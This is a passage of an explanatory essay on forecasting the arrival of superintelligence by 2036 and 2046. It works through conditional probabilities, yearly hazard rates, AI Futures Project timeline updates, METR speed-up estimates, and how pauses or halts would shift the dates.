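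Correcting the surveys by the size of their worst error would also be a mistake. Researchers expected a problem of Millennium Prize standard to take about 29 years, and it took less than two, so they were wrong by a factor of about 17. Dividing the institute's figure of 24 years to AGI by 17 would put AGI in the autumn of 2027. But someone who started from *AI 2027* would have to add a year or more instead, because progress has been slower than it predicted.

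80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five groups of experts and found that every group had shortened its estimates and none looked especially reliable. The surveys are still a useful check. They suggest a roughly 10 to 20% chance of superintelligence by 2036, and respondents have usually underestimated the speed of AI progress in recent years. Someone who forecasts a chance below that range needs a specific reason to think progress will stall, while someone who forecasts above 90% needs to explain why they haven't missed something, as Simon did.

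## Turning the evidence into a probability for 2036 and 2046

The surveys suggest a rough range for 2036, but they don't show how to turn evidence about chips, data, judgement and robots into a single number. One method is to estimate a probability for each of the four parts and multiply them, which works only if the forecaster accounts for how the parts affect one another.

### Multiplying the four parts

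Suppose a forecaster gives computing power a 90% chance of being sufficient by 2036, data 80%, judgement and emotion-like control 70%, and physical machines 60%. These figures are examples, not estimates. If the four were independent, the chance that all are sufficient by 2036 would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 30%.

But the parts are linked. A training method that needed far fewer examples would help with data, judgement and robots' hands all at once, and a collapse in investment would hurt all four. Success in one part therefore makes success in the others more likely. To allow for this, the forecaster can estimate each chance on the assumption that the parts before it have already succeeded:

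| Part | Example chance by itself | Example chance if the parts above it succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 90% | 90% |
| Data | 80% | 90% |
| Judgement and emotion-like control | 70% | 85% |
| Physical machines | 60% | 80% |
| All four | 30% | 55% |

The two columns of opinions are consistent with each other, apart from a little rounding. If there is a 90% chance of enough computing and an 80% chance of enough data overall, the chance of enough data given enough computing can be at most 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or 89%.

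However strongly the four parts are linked, the chance of all four can't exceed 60%, the chance of the least likely one. If success in one part never makes another less likely, the chance of all four also can't fall below 30%. The forecaster can narrow this range only by judging how strongly the parts are linked.

The definition of superintelligence matters about as much. Bostrom's definition leaves out the physical part, and without that part the independent chances multiply to 50% and the linked ones to 69%.

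### Two opposite errors

Treating linked steps as independent makes a forecast too low, and the error grows with the number of steps. A forecaster who divided the argument into ten steps and gave each a 90% chance would get 35%. Dividing it into twenty steps at 90% each would give 12%, even if the forecaster had found no new reason for doubt.

A forecast that overlooks a necessary part will be too high. The 55% is the chance that the four parts are ready, but they may not be enough. For example, a machine might also need to keep learning after its release. If there is an 80% chance that the four parts are enough, the forecast falls to 44% (0.55 × 0.8).

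The four parts may not all be necessary either. Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036 even if at least one part isn't ready, perhaps because robots turn out not to matter. That adds 9 percentage points (0.45 × 0.2), for a total of 53%. The two corrections nearly cancel out in this example, but they wouldn't for someone who thought a missing ingredient was likely.

### Using a chance for each year

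A forecaster can also directly estimate how likely superintelligence is to arrive in any given year if it hasn't arrived already, without breaking the question into steps. At 5% a year, for example, the chance that it doesn't arrive in ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That leaves a 40% chance by 2036, and the same calculation for twenty years gives 64% by 2046. This method avoids the risk of leaving out a step, but the forecaster still needs a reason for choosing 5%.

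The rate also may not stay the same. It could rise if AI speeds up research, or if new data centres let developers try methods that they can't afford today. But it could fall if success depends on rapid growth in computing, because that growth can't continue at its present pace for long. Three example patterns show how much this matters:

| Chance each year | By 2036 | By 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 40% | 64% |
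| 2% for five years, then 8% | 40% | 74% |
| 8% for five years, then 2% | 40% | 51% |

The patterns agree about 2036 and differ by 23 points about 2046, so a forecast for the nearer date doesn't determine the later one.

Forecasters should also lower the rate if years pass without success. Suppose someone thinks the rate is equally likely to be 9% or 1%, which averages 5%. Ten years without superintelligence would make 1% much more plausible and lower the average to about 3.4%. Allowing for this from the start gives 35% by 2036 and 52% by 2046, instead of the 40% and 64% that a fixed 5% rate gives.

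### How the AI Futures Project makes its forecasts

The AI Futures Project models how quickly AI improves and how much that improvement speeds up further research, instead of multiplying separate estimates. One of its milestones is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The group has changed its forecasts several times in a year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

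Four months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was faster growth in METR's time horizons. Another was that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo. He had thought an automated coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability, and he cut that to one year. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

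In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's version is simple enough to follow by hand:

1. AI currently makes programmers at AI companies 2 times as fast, so the gain over working without it is 1.
2. The gain doubles every five months.
3. An automated coder would correspond to programmers working 20 times as fast, a gain of 19.
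4. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

The three forecasters then adjusted the full model's results using their own judgement. Halstead, for example, thought the model was too confident when it gave an automated coder a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for things that nobody had thought of. Their final forecasts for an automated coder were:

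| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They agreed to within five months on the earliest plausible date but differed by forty years on the latest. Although Lifland is well known for short timelines, he gave a 10% chance that coding would not be fully automated until after October 2070.

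### The November 2026 update

METR's report on Anthropic led the group to revise its forecasts again within three months. If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling METR found, AI alone would produce a 1.8-fold increase if the causes add, or about a 1.7-fold increase (2^0.8) if they multiply. Lifland and colleagues use 1.7.

They estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in six ways:

| Method | Date |
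|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which assumes that better software alone can cause an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
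| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

For the last method, the group ran its model many times with different settings and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Half of these runs reached a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, that date moved later, because a rise from 1.2-fold to 1.7-fold by November was slower than the rise in most of the runs that matched November alone.

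All the forecasters concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. In August Lifland had given even odds that an automated coder, an easier milestone, would arrive by January 2030. All these forecasts are conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on METR's estimate or on information from Anthropic. If METR has mistaken a temporary jump for a trend, that error makes several of the dates too early.

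The model's recent failure is a bigger problem. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance. Suppose someone had been 80% sure that the model was sound, and thought such a speed-up had a 4% chance if it was sound and a 20% chance if it wasn't. After seeing the speed-up, they should be only 44% sure that the model was sound. Filtering the runs assumes that the model's structure is right and only its settings were wrong. Lifland and colleagues considered changes to both, but called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions about what had gone wrong.

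### How much the objections would change the date

Changing one assumption can move the group's forecast by more than a year. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the group's model to separate two kinds of research taste. One is knowing which results from small experiments will hold up in large training runs, which a company can check. The other is knowing whether a higher score reflects anything useful, which is much harder to check.

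If both improve by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, ronbodkin's model gives top-expert-dominating AI in June 2027. If the second improves by only 0.5 standard deviations, the date becomes February 2029. That 20-month difference is large for a company planning its safety work, but both dates are well before 2036.

Naam thinks forecasts like these start from exaggerated estimates of what AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google with the lengths people extrapolate from benchmarks. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

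A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the length of real tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it will reach the length the extrapolations already assume in about 20 months. If it doubles every year, that will take five years. The rate therefore matters more than the starting point, and Naam reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. Four months is a short record, but if growth stays that slow, it would be a serious reason to expect later dates.

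Cotra notes that if the speed-up keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz warns that small changes in how fast AI accelerates can change the date dramatically. Even so, most arguments about acceleration concern whether AI that can do AI research arrives in 2027, 2029 or the early 2030s. Tadepalli's doubt about the step from AI research to every other field matters more for the 2036 probability, because that step could add many years.

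### Delays with political and economic causes

Even if engineers could build a superintelligence by 2036, it might not exist by then, because developers might choose to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called on the industry to slow its improvement of AI. Two months later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model pursues the goals its developers intend). No incident had prompted the delay. He called it very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

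Anthropic's six-week pause in its training run will probably have little effect on the date of superintelligence. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a modelled delay of only 2 to 3 days in reaching dangerous capabilities, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's research continues during the pause, so the company can still improve its methods.

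Making companies wait before they use a new model for AI research would have more effect. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei has proposed a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates assume that companies keep to the wait until the milestones arrive:

| Waiting period | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
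| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges. Even a five-month delay would hardly change a ten-year forecast. If the chance of superintelligence arriving is a constant 5% a year, the delay would lower the chance that it arrives by 2036 by just over one percentage point.

A halt lasting years would matter much more. The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If governments adopted the proposal and it worked, superintelligence would not arrive by 2036 but could still arrive by 2046.

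Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, a halt in the United States alone might delay the world's first superintelligence by only about a year, provided Chinese developers kept up their pace without American advances to learn from. Lifland also thinks a slowdown of many years would probably require an international agreement, but he wants companies to pause while governments negotiate one.

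A forecaster can account for a possible halt by averaging the forecasts with and without one, weighted by how likely each case is. Suppose the chance of superintelligence without a halt is 55% by 2036 and 75% by 2046, and there is a 20% chance that governments soon agree to stop for ten years. A ten-year halt would leave no chance by 2036 and would reduce the chance by 2046 to 55%, the figure for 2036 without a halt. The weighted averages are then 44% by 2036 and 71% by 2046.

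- By 2036: 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 0% = 44%
- By 2046: 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 55% = 71%

War is harder to allow for. Fighting over Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips, could slow the growth of computing power for years. But a war could also lead governments to spend far more on AI and ignore safety rules. A loss of funding would slow data centre construction, though existing centres would probably keep running under new owners. Ordinary regulation, such as compulsory testing, seems more likely to delay superintelligence by months than by decades.

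Each of these risks depends on technical progress. Governments are more likely to impose a halt if AI improves alarmingly fast, and investors are more likely to withdraw if it disappoints them. A forecaster should therefore assign a higher probability to a halt in the scenarios where superintelligence would otherwise come soonest.

### Weighing the models against the surveys

People surveyed about when AI will arrive have presumably already allowed for deliberate slowdowns, so a forecaster needs to correct only the model-based figures for them before combining those figures with the survey answers.

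As an example, suppose that models like the group's imply an 85% chance of superintelligence by 2036 and 93% by 2046 without a slowdown. A 20% chance of a ten-year halt lowers these to 68% and 91%. Suppose also that the surveys imply 15% and 30%. The combined forecast depends on how much weight the models get:

| Weight on the models | By 2036 | By 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 28% | 45% |
| 50% | 42% | 61% |
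| 75% | 55% | 76% |

Survey respondents have underestimated AI for several years, which is a good reason not to give their forecasts most of the weight. But the models failed badly between August and November, and nobody has tested their account of how AI spreads from research to other fields. Roughly equal weights seem sensible, and with these inputs they give about 40% by 2036 and 60% by 2046. Readers who think the 85% is too high or the 15% too low can recalculate with their own numbers.

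### Which assumptions lead to which dates

A forecaster can calculate what they would have to believe to expect superintelligence by a particular date. They first estimate how many years the remaining progress would take at the pace before AI began to help with research. Nobody knows this number, but for scale, GPT-3 and GPT-6 came out about six years apart. Dividing the estimate by how many times faster research goes with AI's help gives the time that AI research will take. The forecaster then adds any extra time for the slowest fields to catch up, and the length of any halt. People whose definition of superintelligence includes physical work should count robotics among the slowest fields.

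For example, progress that would take ten years at the old pace takes 5.6 years at 1.8 times that pace. Adding two years for the slowest fields gives 7.6 years, or 2034 if we count from the end of 2026. The table uses paces of 1.44 and 1.8, which follow from METR's doubling if AI accounts for 44% or 80% of it. In one row, the pace instead starts at 2 and doubles every year. All the other inputs are examples.

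| Progress needed, in years at the old pace | New pace | Extra years for the slowest fields | Years of halt | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 times, doubling every year | 2 | 0 | 2031 | By 2036 |
| 10 | 1.8 times | 2 | 0 | 2034 | By 2036 |
| 10 | 1.44 times | 2 | 0 | 2035 | By 2036 |
| 10 | 1.8 times | 8 | 0 | 2040 | 2036 to 2046 |
| 20 | 1.44 times | 2 | 0 | 2042 | 2036 to 2046 |
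| 10 | 1.8 times | 2 | 10 | 2044 | 2036 to 2046 |
| 20 | No faster | 2 | 0 | 2048 | Later |
| 40 | 1.8 times | 2 | 0 | 2051 | Later |
| 20 | 1.8 times | 8 | 10 | 2056 | Later |
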